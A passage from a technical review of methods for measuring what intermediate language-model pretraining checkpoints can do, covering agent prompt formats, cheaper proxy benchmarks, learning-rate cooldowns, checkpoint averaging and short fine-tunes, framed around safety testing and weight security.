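| Markdown and XML | 3 | 33.00% | 42.00% |
| Markdown and XML | 1 | 27.67% | 32.00% |
| Markdown and XML | 0 | 24.00% | 28.00% |

Many chat models write their tool calls in JSON, a strict notation. A program inside a JSON field needs a special code for every line break and quotation mark, and one mistake can make the whole command unreadable. Chat models practice this extensively during post-training. Switching from JSON to Markdown and XML raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score more than sevenfold, so a tester who used the conventional JSON format would have missed about 87% of the successes.

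With only 100 problems, chance could explain part of the combined format's 4- to 6-point advantage over XML alone, but it could not plausibly explain the gap between JSON and the other formats. MiMo-V2.5 scores higher with every format. A poor format can thus preserve the ranking of two models while making both look far less capable than they are. That underestimate may be acceptable to a developer comparing training recipes, but it could badly mislead someone deciding how well to protect the weights.

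The effect of the opening steps is harder to interpret. They show the base model the document's format, as any few-shot prompt does. They also complete part of the task, because an opening that lists the right folder or reads the right file saves the model a search. Opening steps from an unrelated task would show the format without this help, but Qin and colleagues did not include that control. When they replaced the openings with new ones from another instruction-tuned model, no score moved by more than three percentage points.

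Even without any opening steps, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 24% of the sample, nearly three-quarters of its best score. A safety tester would want both this score, as the safer estimate of what the model can do alone, and the score with three opening steps, which is closer to what a skilled user could get by starting the job and letting the model finish it.

### How attempts fail

MiMo-V2.5 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B failed in different ways on the same 100 problems, which suggests they have different weaknesses. MiMo-V2.5 ended 34% of its attempts without changing any code, often after long and repetitive exploration, but 63% of the changes it did make were correct. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B ended fewer attempts without a change (24%), but only 44% of its changes were correct. Its failed changes tended to be larger and more often broke something that had worked before.

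A model that makes an empty attempt might have fixed the problem if something had pushed it to start editing. A wrong change is better evidence that the model did not know the answer, at least on that attempt. MiMo-V2.5 therefore probably has more to gain from a better scaffold, but its true limit is unlikely to be as high as 63% because it may have left the hardest problems untouched.

The 30-step limit may also hide some ability. Across all 500 problems, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B formally submitted its work in only about 21% of attempts but succeeded in 34%, so the scoring evidently counted unsubmitted changes. Repeated actions ended only 3% of this model's attempts in the smaller sample, so many of the unsubmitted attempts probably ran out of steps. Rerunning a set of failed attempts with a limit of 60 or 100 steps would show how much the 30-step limit lowers the success rate.

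Among hazardous capabilities, these results apply most directly to cyberattacks, because an attacker's agent also reads code, runs commands, tests the results and tries again. But ASAP's tasks were harmless, and its models were well short of the frontier in October 2026. A cybersecurity version would need openings that don't reveal the weakness the model has to find, and a hint other than the one about editing a source file. A real intrusion might also take many more than 30 steps. In biology, a command-line agent tests only the computer-based part of the work.

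### One model at nine points in training

The six base models in the main comparison were finished releases, and some developers include agent data in pretraining, so a checkpoint from the middle of a run may be much less prepared. Qin and colleagues therefore also tested nine checkpoints of a model they had trained themselves, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token. They used SWE-agent on all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, with eight attempts at each.

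Stage 1 was general pretraining. The table gives the results from the end of stage 2 onwards.

| Checkpoint | What the stage introduced | Training context, in tokens | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of stage 2 | Falling learning rate, better data, question-answer and instruction data | 8,000 | 10.15% |
| Two-thirds through stage 3 | Agent records and longer context | 32,000 | 22.95% |
| End of stage 3 | The same | 32,000 | 27.30% |
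| End of stage 4 | Still longer context | 128,000 | 29.95% |
| End of stage 5 | Still longer context | 256,000 | 30.65% |

In the trajectories, the share of turns that the scaffold could read rose from 88.81% to 99.41% between the ends of stages 1 and 2, and valid tool calls rose from 79.78% to 97.06%. At the end of stage 2, the checkpoint could operate the scaffold almost without error, but only 36.33% of its attempts produced a patch (a set of code changes) that could be applied to the project. That share reached 63.88% by the end of stage 3.

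These figures allow a rough division of the rise in pass@1 between stages 2 and 3. Dividing the share of attempts that solved the problem by the share that produced an applicable patch gives the success rate of those patches:

- end of stage 2: 10.15 / 36.33 = 28%
- end of stage 3: 27.30 / 63.88 = 43%

The checkpoint thus produced an applicable patch about 1.8 times as often, and each such patch was about 1.5 times as likely to be correct, which together give the overall 2.7-fold increase. Better command writing can explain little of this increase, because the commands were already almost always readable.

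Qin and colleagues describe the rise as a change in how well the model carries out agent tasks, and the behaviour in the trajectories supports that description. That behaviour does not show what caused the change, because stage 3 introduced agent records and longer training sequences together. The stage 2 checkpoint had trained on sequences of only 8,000 tokens, and the researchers used YaRN, a technique for stretching a model's context window, to run it on longer documents. Under ASAP's settings, a single command's output can run to 100,000 characters, roughly three times what fits in 8,000 tokens. The stage 2 checkpoint may have been able to fix a problem but failed to use what it had read in a file ten steps earlier.

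Two branches from the end of stage 2 would help separate these effects, one trained on long ordinary documents without agent records and the other on agent records in short sequences. If the first branch gained most of the 17 points, the low score at stage 2 would mainly reflect a short context window, which a thief could extend with fairly little compute. If the second gained most of them, the agent records would be the likelier cause. Without this comparison, the study can't show how much of the later performance the stage 2 checkpoint could already have achieved under better conditions. Still, a checkpoint with no agent records in its listed training data could solve one real software problem in ten, which is more than most testers would have found with an ordinary scaffold.

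Qin and colleagues also argue that ASAP detects progress that conventional tests miss. Over the last third of stages 1, 3 and 4, ASAP's pass@1 rose by 2.23, 4.35 and 1.10 percentage points, while the average of their conventional tests changed by +0.25, +0.09 and −0.13 points. In stage 2, which had question-answer data, the conventional tests rose more, by 2.31 points compared with 0.73 for ASAP. A larger change is more informative only if the measure isn't also noisier, and comparing two checkpoints can't show whether it is. Measuring noise over a run's last few checkpoints, as Heineman and colleagues do, would give a fairer comparison. The gain in stage 3 is large enough to be convincing, but the gains of about one point may partly reflect the choice of checkpoint.

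### Cheaper substitutes for running the agent

An agent benchmark needs a separate working environment for every attempt. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) estimated that running one SWE-bench Verified task with Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs about $1.19, while a question from most ordinary benchmarks costs less than two cents. A developer who tests many checkpoints would like to infer the agent score from results on the ordinary questions.

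*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) turns successful trajectories into questions, 3,727 about software engineering and 2,255 about online research. Some questions show the start of a trajectory and ask the model to pick the most sensible next plan from several options. Others ask for the next command, and the answer must match the original exactly. Further questions test single skills, such as finding the faulty lines in a file or choosing the patch that works. The wrong options include plans with steps missing or out of order, and patches that failed to fix the problem. Solved examples in the prompt show the base model how to answer.

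The researchers compared base models' scores on these questions with the same models' SWE-bench Verified scores after post-training. The correlation was strong, much stronger than for general tests of knowledge, mathematics or short programs. Six models with almost the same score on the knowledge test MMLU differed by about 30 points on SWE-bench Verified after post-training. However, the comparison covers only a modest number of models, which their developers post-trained in different ways. It does not show that the questions can track a single model's progress during pretraining.

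Individual scores can also be badly wrong. GLM-4.5's base model matched none of the 241 commands in the issue-fixing section, although it matched 43% of the commands for setting up software. The zero probably reflects a problem with the format or the long prompts, because GLM-4.5 solved between 16% and 20% of real software problems on a single attempt in the ASAP tests. More generally, exact matching counts an equally good command as wrong if it differs from the original agent's, for example when both search for the same file. The 2025 paper called end-to-end agent tests of base models infeasible. Its first author, Jiarui Qin, was also first author of the ASAP paper, which ran such tests a year later.

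PACE instead predicts agent scores from questions that need not resemble agent work. Song and colleagues began with 14 models whose scores they knew on four agent benchmarks and on 19 ordinary ones. For each agent benchmark, they selected 100 ordinary questions by two criteria: how closely success on the question followed the models' agent scores, and how much the question contributed to the overall differences between models. They then fitted weights so that

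predicted agent score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀

where xᵢ is a model's score on question i and wᵢ is the weight of that question. This is a simplified form, since the full method averages two such predictions. To test it, they left out one model at a time, chose the questions and weights using the other 13, and predicted the missing model's score.

On SWE-bench Verified, the average error was 2.09 percentage points, and the method picked the better of two models 78.54% of the time. Across all four agent benchmarks, the figures were 3.80 points and 84.37%. The small error on SWE-bench Verified is limited evidence of accuracy, because the rank correlation was only 0.67. If most of the models have similar scores, guessing the average score for every model would also give a small error.

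All 14 models had been through post-training. Song and colleagues suggest that developers could use PACE to monitor training checkpoints, but they warn that errors may grow for models unlike those used to fit its weights. A base checkpoint differs greatly from those models and may fail many of the questions because it does not follow instructions. The formula would then predict a low agent score whether or not the checkpoint had the underlying skills. The selection for SWE-bench Verified also relies heavily on questions about images, which a text-only checkpoint could not answer, even though the benchmark's own tasks are text only. A developer could fit new weights to its own past checkpoints if it knew how well each one had performed after post-training.

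The simplest substitute is likelihood, the probability that the checkpoint assigns to existing text. For a successful trajectory, a tester can calculate the bits per byte of the agent's own steps, each given everything before it. The calculation should leave out the tools' replies, such as file listings and test output, because they take up much of a typical trajectory and including them would mostly measure how well the model predicts computer output. Likelihood can be measured without a working environment but, like the other probability measures, it does not test whether the model can recover from its own mistakes. Qin and colleagues (2026) mention that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has explored trajectory likelihood, but they report no figure for how well it predicts later scores.

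Cursor has published some evidence on whether the likelihood a model assigns to ordinary code predicts its rewards in RL. The company continued pretraining one Qwen model with three different amounts of compute, then gave each version the same brief supervised fine-tuning and an identical RL run. Versions with a lower loss on Cursor's private code earned higher rewards in RL. This is encouraging, but it comes from only three versions of one model, and Cursor measured the loss after fine-tuning, not on the base checkpoints.

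Comparing different models is harder. When Cursor chose a base model for its coding agent, DeepSeek V3.2 gave the company's code the highest likelihood, but Cursor chose Kimi K2.5, which scored 83.2% on a test of coding knowledge against DeepSeek's 68.9% and also ran efficiently on its computers. Cursor did not train an agent from each candidate, so nobody can check whether DeepSeek would have made a better one.

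Cursor deliberately left agent benchmarks out of this choice because it found them less predictive of final performance, which it attributes to RL drastically changing a model's agentic abilities. It gives no data for this claim. Qin and colleagues found that four models kept their ASAP ranking after the same fine-tuning recipe, but their study used no RL. Both could be right if fine-tuning mostly preserves the ranking of models and long RL runs can change it. Cursor's objection also applies to forecasting how the finished agent will perform, whereas a developer deciding how to guard a checkpoint needs to know what it can already do. A successful attempt in a working environment shows this more directly than any probability or set of static questions.

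## What does a brief learning-rate cooldown reveal?

Prompts and scaffolds leave a checkpoint's weights unchanged. Weights saved during the stable phase are unsettled, which lowers the checkpoint's scores. A tester can remove much of this effect by branching from the checkpoint, running a brief cooldown, and testing the cooled model with the same prompts and scaffolds.

### Why the stable phase hides progress

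At each step, the training program uses a batch of text to estimate which change to the weights would lower the loss. A batch is a small sample, so the estimate contains random error. A high learning rate magnifies this error along with the useful part of the step, and the weights keep overshooting good values and coming back.

Take a single weight θ with the loss ½hθ², so that its best value is zero and h measures how steeply the loss rises on either side. Let η be the learning rate and σ² the variance of the random error. After many steps at a constant rate, the loss stays above its minimum by an average of

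excess loss = ησ² / (2(2 − ηh)), or about ησ²/4 when ηh is small

More training at the same rate does not reduce this excess, but halving the rate roughly halves it. A low rate throughout would be worse, because each step covers only a share ηh of the remaining distance and progress would be very slow wherever h is small. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes training at a high rate followed by a cooldown as movement through a river valley. The high rate carries the weights downstream while they bounce between the steep walls, and the cooldown lets them settle near the river.

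Testing many neighbouring stable-phase checkpoints and keeping the best is a poor replacement for a cooldown. *How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?* (2019) found a clear gap between the best scores before and after the rate was lowered. Without a lower rate, performance levelled off and fluctuated but never caught up. This contradicts an older account, in which a lower rate merely makes training more likely to reach a good solution that a high rate would also reach now and then. Under that account, the two best scores should be equal.

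The same effect can mislead someone watching the loss. Koutsiaris (2026), in *Daedalus-150M*, trained a 160-million-parameter model whose loss barely moved between about step 20,000 and step 68,461, while the learning rate was at its peak. An observer thought training had stalled, but most of the remaining improvement came in the cooldown. A safety team could make the same mistake and conclude that a model had stopped gaining ability.

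### How to cool a branch

Many earlier language models used a cosine schedule, in which the rate at step t is

η = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(πt/T))

The planned length T affects the rate at every step, so the developer has to choose it in advance. The warmup-stable-decay schedule does not have this restriction. If the warmup ends at step W and the cooldown runs from step S to step T, then

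- during warmup, η = η_max × t/W
- during the stable phase, η = η_max
- during a linear cooldown, η = η_max × (1 − x), where x = (t − S)/(T − S)

Here x is the share of the cooldown already completed. A common alternative replaces the last line with η = η_max × (1 − √x), which falls faster at first. A quarter of the way through the cooldown, the linear version is at 75% of the peak rate and the square-root version is at 50%. Halfway through, they are at 50% and 29%.

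Hu and colleagues popularized this schedule in 2024 with MiniCPM, a family of small language models. That year, Hägele and colleagues showed that constant-rate training followed by a short cooldown gives predictable results, so one long run can supply finished models of several training lengths. They preferred the square-root shape, while other researchers have argued for the linear one. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) partly reconciles these views by showing that, in theory, results improve equally fast with many cooldown shapes as runs get longer, provided that the rate does not fall too slowly at the very end.

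A tester cools a branch as follows:

1. Copy the weights, together with the running averages that the training program uses to scale its steps.
2. Start a separate run on the same data mixture and lower the rate to zero.
3. Test the final weights against the main run's checkpoint at the same number of tokens.

The comparison in step 3 matters because the branch also learns from the text it sees while cooling. A branch that starts at 4 trillion tokens and cools for 1 trillion has trained on a quarter more text than the checkpoint it came from. The main run at 5 trillion tokens has seen as much text as the branch, so the remaining difference between them comes from the learning rate.

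### How much the scores rise

In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, each once at a constant learning rate and once with a final cooldown to zero, on the same data. They tested both versions on seven multiple-choice tests of science and common sense, without solved examples in the prompt.

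| Model size | Fall in loss due to the cooldown | Rise in average task score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.071 | 0.5 points |
| 8 billion | 0.113 | 0.8 points |

A fall in loss of 0.071 makes each token about 7% more probable on average. These gains multiply across tokens, so a typical 100-token passage would become about 1,200 times as probable. A cooldown could therefore greatly change scores on a test that measures the probability of a long expert answer.

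The task scores barely moved, and the small rises may be noise. Two other 1-billion-parameter models in the study, trained with linear and cosine schedules, had the same loss but differed by 2.5 points in average task score. The multiple-choice results give little reason to think a cooldown uncovers much knowledge, but they don't rule out a larger effect on written solutions or agent tasks.

A cooldown can also lower loss by much less. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, applied a cooldown to eight versions of a 150-million-parameter model, each trained many times over on the same 75 million tokens. Loss fell by 0.003 to 0.017 in five versions and by 0.086 in one, and did not fall in the other two. The version with the largest fall had been training on two kinds of altered text that interfered with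 each other. A cooldown can't do much for a model that has already begun to memorise its data, as most of these had.

The length of the cooldown also matters. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) follows Hägele and colleagues in giving 20% of training as the usual length, and Koutsiaris used 45%. A cooldown branched from late in a frontier run would therefore be short relative to the run, but not in absolute terms.

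Li and colleagues' theory gives a way to estimate what a shorter cooldown would miss. Up to constant factors, it describes the loss above its minimum after k steps as

excess loss = S(t_k) + Σ K(t_k − t_j) × η_j²

where t is the sum of all the learning rates so far. S is what the model has still to learn, and it falls as t grows. The sum counts leftover noise. Step j adds noise in proportion to η_j², and K gives the share that remains after the later steps. For the models in the theory, K(t) = (c + t)^−(2 − 1/q), where c is a constant and a larger q means that noise fades faster.

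Setting q = 2, c = 1 and a peak rate of 0.1, all invented for illustration, a linear cooldown would remove these shares of the noise:

| Steps in the cooldown | Share of the noise removed |
|---|---|
| 200 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 62% |
| 5,000 | 78% |
| 25,000 | 88% |

A short cooldown therefore gives much of the benefit, and each further gain requires a much longer one. The theory also implies that for hard tasks, the optimal cooldown takes up a smaller share of training as runs get longer, although it still grows in number of steps. Li and colleagues proved their results for kernel regression, a much simpler kind of model, and cite earlier evidence that the same formula describes language-model pretraining. The pattern in the table is more reliable than its percentages. A tester can check the pattern by cooling two branches from the same checkpoint for different numbers of steps.

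### Intermediate checkpoints against complete short runs

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested how far an ordinary checkpoint falls short of a finished model with the same amount of training. They took checkpoints at 20 billion and 40 billion tokens from a run planned for 160 billion, and trained separate models for exactly those token counts, each with a complete learning-rate schedule. They gave all four the same short supervised fine-tune on 100,000 examples and tested them on the two easiest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. Multiple-choice accuracy was measured before the fine-tune, and the other columns give the scores for one attempt and for sixteen.

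| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | MATH level 1 | MATH level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, complete run | 46.43% | 2.75% / 17.85% | 3.36% / 15.10% |
| 20 billion tokens, checkpoint | 46.07% | 2.52% / 11.44% | 1.90% / 12.64% |
| 40 billion tokens, complete run | 49.38% | 2.97% / 17.96% | 3.36% / 14.88% |
| 40 billion tokens, checkpoint | 49.06% | 1.37% / 9.38% | 2.68% / 8.72% |

The checkpoints trailed the finished models by only about 0.3 points on multiple-choice questions. With sixteen attempts at the mathematics problems, they trailed by 2.5 to 8.6 points, and at 40 billion tokens the finished model solved nearly twice as many level 1 problems as the checkpoint. A tester who relied on multiple choice would have thought the checkpoints were almost as good as the finished models.

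The checkpoints' trend over time is also misleading. Between 20 billion and 40 billion tokens, their sixteen-attempt scores fell on both levels, while those of the complete runs hardly changed. Someone following the main run could have concluded that its mathematical ability was declining.

Qi and colleagues attribute the gap to the missing learning-rate decay and to differences in how often the models saw repeated data. They did not run a cooldown from either checkpoint, so the experiment does not show how much of the gap a brief one would close. The single-attempt scores are all below 4%, so small differences between them are unreliable. EvoLM's models had at most 4 billion parameters, and stronger models might show a different gap.

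Yano and colleagues' results after fine-tuning suggest the opposite. Their constant-rate models had a higher loss than the cooled ones before fine-tuning, but afterwards had a higher average score on three tests of instruction-following, knowledge and truthfulness. They beat the best model with a falling rate by 0.3 points at 1 billion parameters and 1.1 points at 8 billion. The researchers also found that the loss rises less sharply around the constant-rate models' solutions, which may make these models easier to adapt.

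The two studies differ in subject and design. Yano and colleagues searched for the best fine-tuning learning rate for each model, which may have helped the uncooled models. Fine-tuning also usually ends with a falling learning rate, which can have some of the same effect as a cooldown. A tester should cool a checkpoint before prompting it directly. For fine-tuning, it is safer to try starting from both the cooled and the original weights, because thieves could use whichever gave them the better model.

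### Lower rate or better data?

Developers often switch to richer data when they lower the learning rate, so the rise in scores has two possible causes. In the ASAP study, for example, the second stage of training for the 30-billion-parameter model combined a falling rate with better text and question-answer data. Separating the causes requires training four branches from one checkpoint, one for each combination of data mixture (old or new) and learning rate (constant or cooldown).

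Yano and colleagues ran the last two of these, training models from the stable phase for a second stage on a richer data mixture. Lowering the learning rate during that stage cut the loss by 0.062 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.102 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Average task scores rose by 0.1 and 2.1 points. The effect on loss is close to what they found on ordinary data, so the lower rate has a benefit apart from that of the richer mixture.

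In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) instead changed the data and kept the rest of the training the same. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 128 billion tokens, starting with web text and replacing part of it with specialised data partway through. After fine-tuning, a mixture with 20% code lowered the loss on Python code by 0.286, and one with 12% mathematics lowered the loss on school mathematics problems by 0.091. Data from an unrelated subject made almost no difference to either. These effects may be larger than a brief cooldown would produce, because the code was introduced a tenth of the way through the run and the mathematics about a third of the way through.

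The effect on problem-solving can be much larger. Qi and colleagues took a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens and continued pretraining it on another 50 billion, mostly mathematics. After the same fine-tuning, the model with the extra stage solved 21.01% of a cleaned-up set of school problems, compared with 6.04% for the model without it. Lowering the learning rate alone has not been shown to produce a comparable gain. If a branch cooled on specialised text improves sharply in that specialism, the data is the first explanation to check.

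Some developers use this sensitivity to choose their training data. In an annealing test, they cool a partly trained model on a mixture that includes a candidate dataset and see which scores improve. Meta used these tests for Llama 3, and the Allen Institute for AI used them for OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. The method suits small specialised datasets because the developer can give them a large share of a short run, and the low learning rate at the end makes the results less noisy. Cooling a second copy of the partly trained model on the ordinary mixture shows how much of the improvement would have happened without the candidate dataset.

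A safety tester who wants to know what a checkpoint already contains needs to know whether the cooldown taught the model something new or made it better at using what it knew. The difference doesn't matter when the cooldown is used to choose data. If a branch cools for 50 billion tokens and 30% of them are about virology, it will train on 15 billion virology tokens, possibly more than in all its earlier training. A good score afterwards is then weak evidence of what the original checkpoint contained. Cooling on the ordinary mixture keeps new learning small. The specialised branch is still worth running if the tester wants to know what a thief with the same data could build, and the report should then describe the data.

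### Averaging checkpoints without training

A developer that has saved several checkpoints can get a similar effect by averaging them, weight by weight:

M_avg = w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + … + w_N M_N

where M₁ to M_N are the checkpoints and the shares w₁ to w_N add up to 1. If the weights are bouncing between the valley's walls, the errors of different checkpoints partly cancel.

Averaging checkpoints can approximate a cooldown. In an equal average of four evenly spaced checkpoints, each has a share of one quarter. All four include the training before the first checkpoint, so that training counts in full. Only three include the changes made between the first and second, so those changes count for 75%. The next two sets of changes count for 50% and 25%. The later changes shrink in steps, much as they would in a linear cooldown, and unequal shares can imitate other cooldown shapes. *WSM* (2025) gives a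 general method for converting a cooldown schedule into a set of shares. The match is only approximate because the training program computed each change at unsettled weights, whereas a real cooldown would have computed the later changes at more settled ones.

The Chinese technology company ByteDance ran the largest test, reported in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025). Averaging stable-phase checkpoints raised the score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from 31.1 to 36.6 for a model with 13 billion parameters and from 54.3 to 61.6 for one with 100 billion. Because the test used fairly large models and had them write programs, its results are more relevant to frontier checkpoints than most evidence on cooldowns. They also suggest that unsettled weights hurt written answers more than Yano and colleagues' multiple-choice scores imply.

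The researchers then compared averaging with a real cooldown. They split the 13-billion-parameter run at 1.4 trillion tokens and trained both branches on 250 billion more, one at a constant learning rate and one with a falling rate. Early on, averages of the constant-rate checkpoints clearly beat the cooling branch, whose rate was still high. By the end, the two performed about equally.

Averaging works only with suitable checkpoints. The best spacing was about 8 billion tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 80 billion for the 100-billion-parameter one. The researchers settled on ten checkpoints as a compromise. At the wider spacing, ten checkpoints span 720 billion tokens, so the average includes weights that are well out of date. Outdated weights make the average worse early in training. At 204 billion tokens, averages of the smaller model's checkpoints spaced 16 billion or more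 tokens apart did worse than the latest checkpoint alone.

Averaging can also fail late in training. *MetaGPT* (2024) averaged eight checkpoints of Baichuan2-7B, an open model, from between 1.70 and 1.77 trillion tokens. The averaged model scored 27.80 over five tests, below both the best single checkpoint (29.33) and the mean of the eight (28.18). Weighting the checkpoints unequally, using the paper's own method, raised the score to 29.38, barely above the best checkpoint. *Extra-Merge* (2026) reviews evidence that runs with high learning rates gain most from averaging, as expected if averaging mainly cancels bouncing. Consistent with this, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports only small possible gains from averaging checkpoints that had already gone through a cooldown.

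A developer can easily add an averaged model to its tests, since averaging needs no training. The result doesn't show what a thief could do with one stolen checkpoint, because averaging requires more than one, but the thief could still run a cooldown.

### Predicting the cooled loss

A developer could also avoid running the cooldown by using Li and colleagues' formula to estimate the final loss. They would fit the formula's constants to the loss curves of earlier runs, then enter the learning-rate schedule of a hypothetical cooldown.

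The learning rate needs to vary in those earlier runs. At a constant rate, the noise term soon levels off, and the fit can't distinguish it from the part of the loss that no training would remove. One or two real cooldowns from early checkpoints would let the fit separate them. The prediction also assumes that the data stays the same, so it covers the effect of lowering the learning rate but not that of a richer data mixture.

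Predicted loss is only a loose guide to capability. Yano and colleagues' two models had equal loss but differed by 2.5 points in task scores, even on easy tests. Average loss on general text may be an even weaker guide to capability in a rare subject such as virology, because a large improvement there would hardly change the average. A developer could apply the formula to the loss on expert answers in that subject, but would have to check the forecasts against real cooldown branches before relying on them. These predictions are most useful for choosing which checkpoints to cool down.

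### Do rankings survive the cooldown?

If a cooldown raised every model's results equally, testers could compare checkpoints without one. Topollai and Choromanska (2026) tested this on a small scale in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, using versions of a 100-million-parameter model that differed in warmup length. They trained with six peak learning rates and started cooldown branches at five points in training, which gave 30 groups of versions to compare. In each branch, the learning rate fell linearly to zero over 5,000 steps.

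The version with the lowest loss before the cooldown still had the lowest loss afterwards in 22 of the 30 groups. Of 223 pairs of versions, 202 (about 91%) kept their order. When the best version changed, the new one had a longer warmup, and its loss was less than 0.01 lower than the old one's. Chen and colleagues also found that the order of their eight versions mostly stayed the same. The main exception was the version that improved by 0.086, which moved from seventh place to sixth.

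Both studies ranked very small models by loss, and those models differed in only one or two training choices. Comparisons are riskier when the methods differ more. *Survey of Optimizers* explains that one optimiser, the rule that turns the estimated changes into steps, may tolerate a high learning rate and lead during the stable phase, while another may gain more from the cooldown and overtake it. Comparing uncooled checkpoints from two developers could therefore give the wrong order.

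Even if the ranking stays the same, every uncooled score may be too low to guide a security decision, as with the JSON format in the agent tests. None of these studies measured a hazardous capability before and after a cooldown, so we don't yet know how much a cooldown would change scores in biology or cybersecurity.

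## What does the same short instruction-tuning recipe show at every checkpoint?

A cooled checkpoint still only continues text, but a short supervised fine-tune can teach it to answer questions. The tester trains a copy of each checkpoint on the same examples, then gives every copy the same tests. Plotting the scores against the amount of pretraining shows how good an assistant each checkpoint would have become after a short fine-tune.

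### How to run the comparison

The tester works in three steps:

1. Choose the dataset, the number of epochs (passes through the dataset), the learning rate and the tests before seeing any results.
2. Fine-tune a copy of each checkpoint with exactly these settings.
3. Ask every copy the same questions in the same format, and plot the scores.

Instruction tuning usually computes the loss only on the answer's tokens, so the model is trained to answer questions rather than write them. For a hazard test, the tester should also remove refusals from the training data.

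The main benefit of using the same recipe is that it gives every checkpoint a common answer format. *Amuro & Char* (Sun and Dredze, 2024) tested the final version of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, on MNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The base model got no answers right when it wrote them freely, and 78.6% right after fine-tuning on the task. But when the researchers compared the probabilities of the three labels instead, the base model scored 32.7%, about as good as guessing. Format failures therefore explain the zero but not the whole rise to 78.6%. These results don't establish whether fine-tuning taught the model the task.

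A fixed recipe makes the results easier to compare, but it does not make the comparison fair to every checkpoint. A simple model divides each score into five parts:

score = overall average + checkpoint effect + recipe effect + interaction + run noise

The recipe effect is the amount by which a recipe raises every checkpoint's score equally. It cancels out when the tester subtracts one checkpoint's score from another's. The interaction is how much more the recipe raises or lowers a particular checkpoint's score, and it remains in the difference. Run noise comes from chance, such as the order of the training examples.

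Suppose a tester tries two learning rates and gets these invented scores:

| Fine-tuning learning rate | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 38% |
| High | 36% | 34% |

The model seems to have declined by two points when tuned only at the high rate and gained eight when tuned only at the low rate. Keeping the better score for each checkpoint gives a gain of two points, which is the most useful figure for a security decision because a thief could also try several rates.

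### The ZGCM-1 test

*ZGCM-1* (ZGCM Team, 2026) used a short fine-tune to track an open model with 7 billion parameters during training. General pretraining covered about 4.2 trillion tokens. Mid-training then added 600 billion tokens with more mathematics, code, reasoning and agent records. The team fine-tuned checkpoints from both stages on the same data, including checkpoints at 15%, 30%, 70%, 77% and 100% of mid-training.

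| Test after the short fine-tune | End of general pretraining | End of mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 35.83% | 74.12% |
| HumanEval+ (short programs) | 43.29% | 73.78% |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 29.57% | 72.64% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 44.17% | 72.63% |

The recipe varied slightly, because the final checkpoint received three epochs of fine-tuning and the others two. Qi and colleagues give some idea of how much this matters, having fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on 100,000 mathematics examples for between 1 and 32 epochs. Its mathematics scores rose until about the eighth epoch, while its scores in other subjects peaked after two to four. The third epoch therefore probably helped ZGCM-1 a little on MATH-500, but it is unlikely to explain much of the 38-point rise. Repeating the final fine-tune with two epochs would show how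 much the extra epoch contributed.

The rise is harder to interpret because the mid-training data included instructions and answers from public fine-tuning collections. The later checkpoints had therefore already been trained on much of what the short fine-tune teaches, which probably contributed to the rise on IFEval in particular. The learning rate was also half as high during mid-training, which may have made the weights somewhat more stable. The scores are still good evidence of what someone could quickly have built from each checkpoint, but they don't show how much of the underlying ability was new.

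The team also tested 54 checkpoints from general pretraining without any fine-tuning, and the results show that testing after a short fine-tune can miss a good deal of a checkpoint's knowledge. The last five checkpoints averaged 59.52% on a subset of 1,425 MMLU questions, but the checkpoint from the end of general pretraining scored only 44.17% on MMLU after the short fine-tune. The two tests may have differed in their questions and prompts, but a 15-point gap is too large to ignore. A tester who relied on the fine-tuned score would have put the checkpoint's knowledge about a quarter too low. The rise during mid-training would also have looked like 28 points, instead of the 13 between the untuned score and the final one.

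In programming, fine-tuning and direct testing gave similar results. The untuned checkpoints averaged 43.54% on HumanEval, and the fine-tuned checkpoint scored 43.29% on HumanEval+, which checks programs more strictly. At the end of general pretraining, then, the short fine-tune showed little sign of bringing out more programming ability than prompting did. Evaluators should therefore test each checkpoint both with and without fine-tuning and keep the higher score.

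The choice of data can matter as much as the checkpoint. In a separate experiment, the ZGCM Team fine-tuned one checkpoint on several versions of the same dataset. Removing the lower-quality examples, about half of the dataset, raised the average over six tests by about one point, from 67.78 to 68.83. But the score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, rose by 10.10 points, and some other scores fell. If a developer had changed datasets between two checkpoints, it could have mistaken the BBH increase for a large gain in reasoning from one checkpoint to the next.

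### Progress that prompting missed

Sun and Dredze ran one of the earliest studies of this kind, when few developers had published intermediate checkpoints. They fine-tuned each of eight OLMo-1B checkpoints separately on four tasks (summarising news, writing questions, MNLI, and recognising paraphrases). Each fine-tune used 6,000 examples for three epochs, or 2,250 updates in batches of eight. They also gave each checkpoint a more general instruction-tuning run. For comparison, they tested the original checkpoints with four solved examples in the prompt.

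With prompting alone, scores on some tasks, such as HellaSwag, rose early in pretraining and then levelled off, while scores on others, including MNLI and news summaries, stayed flat throughout. The table shows the average gain from fine-tuning for each group of tasks, with scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Pretraining step | Gain where prompted scores had risen | Gain where prompted scores stayed flat |
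|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| 18,000 | 4.8 | 14.9 |
| 342,000 | 0.4 | 28.6 |
| 505,000 | 3.0 | 30.4 |
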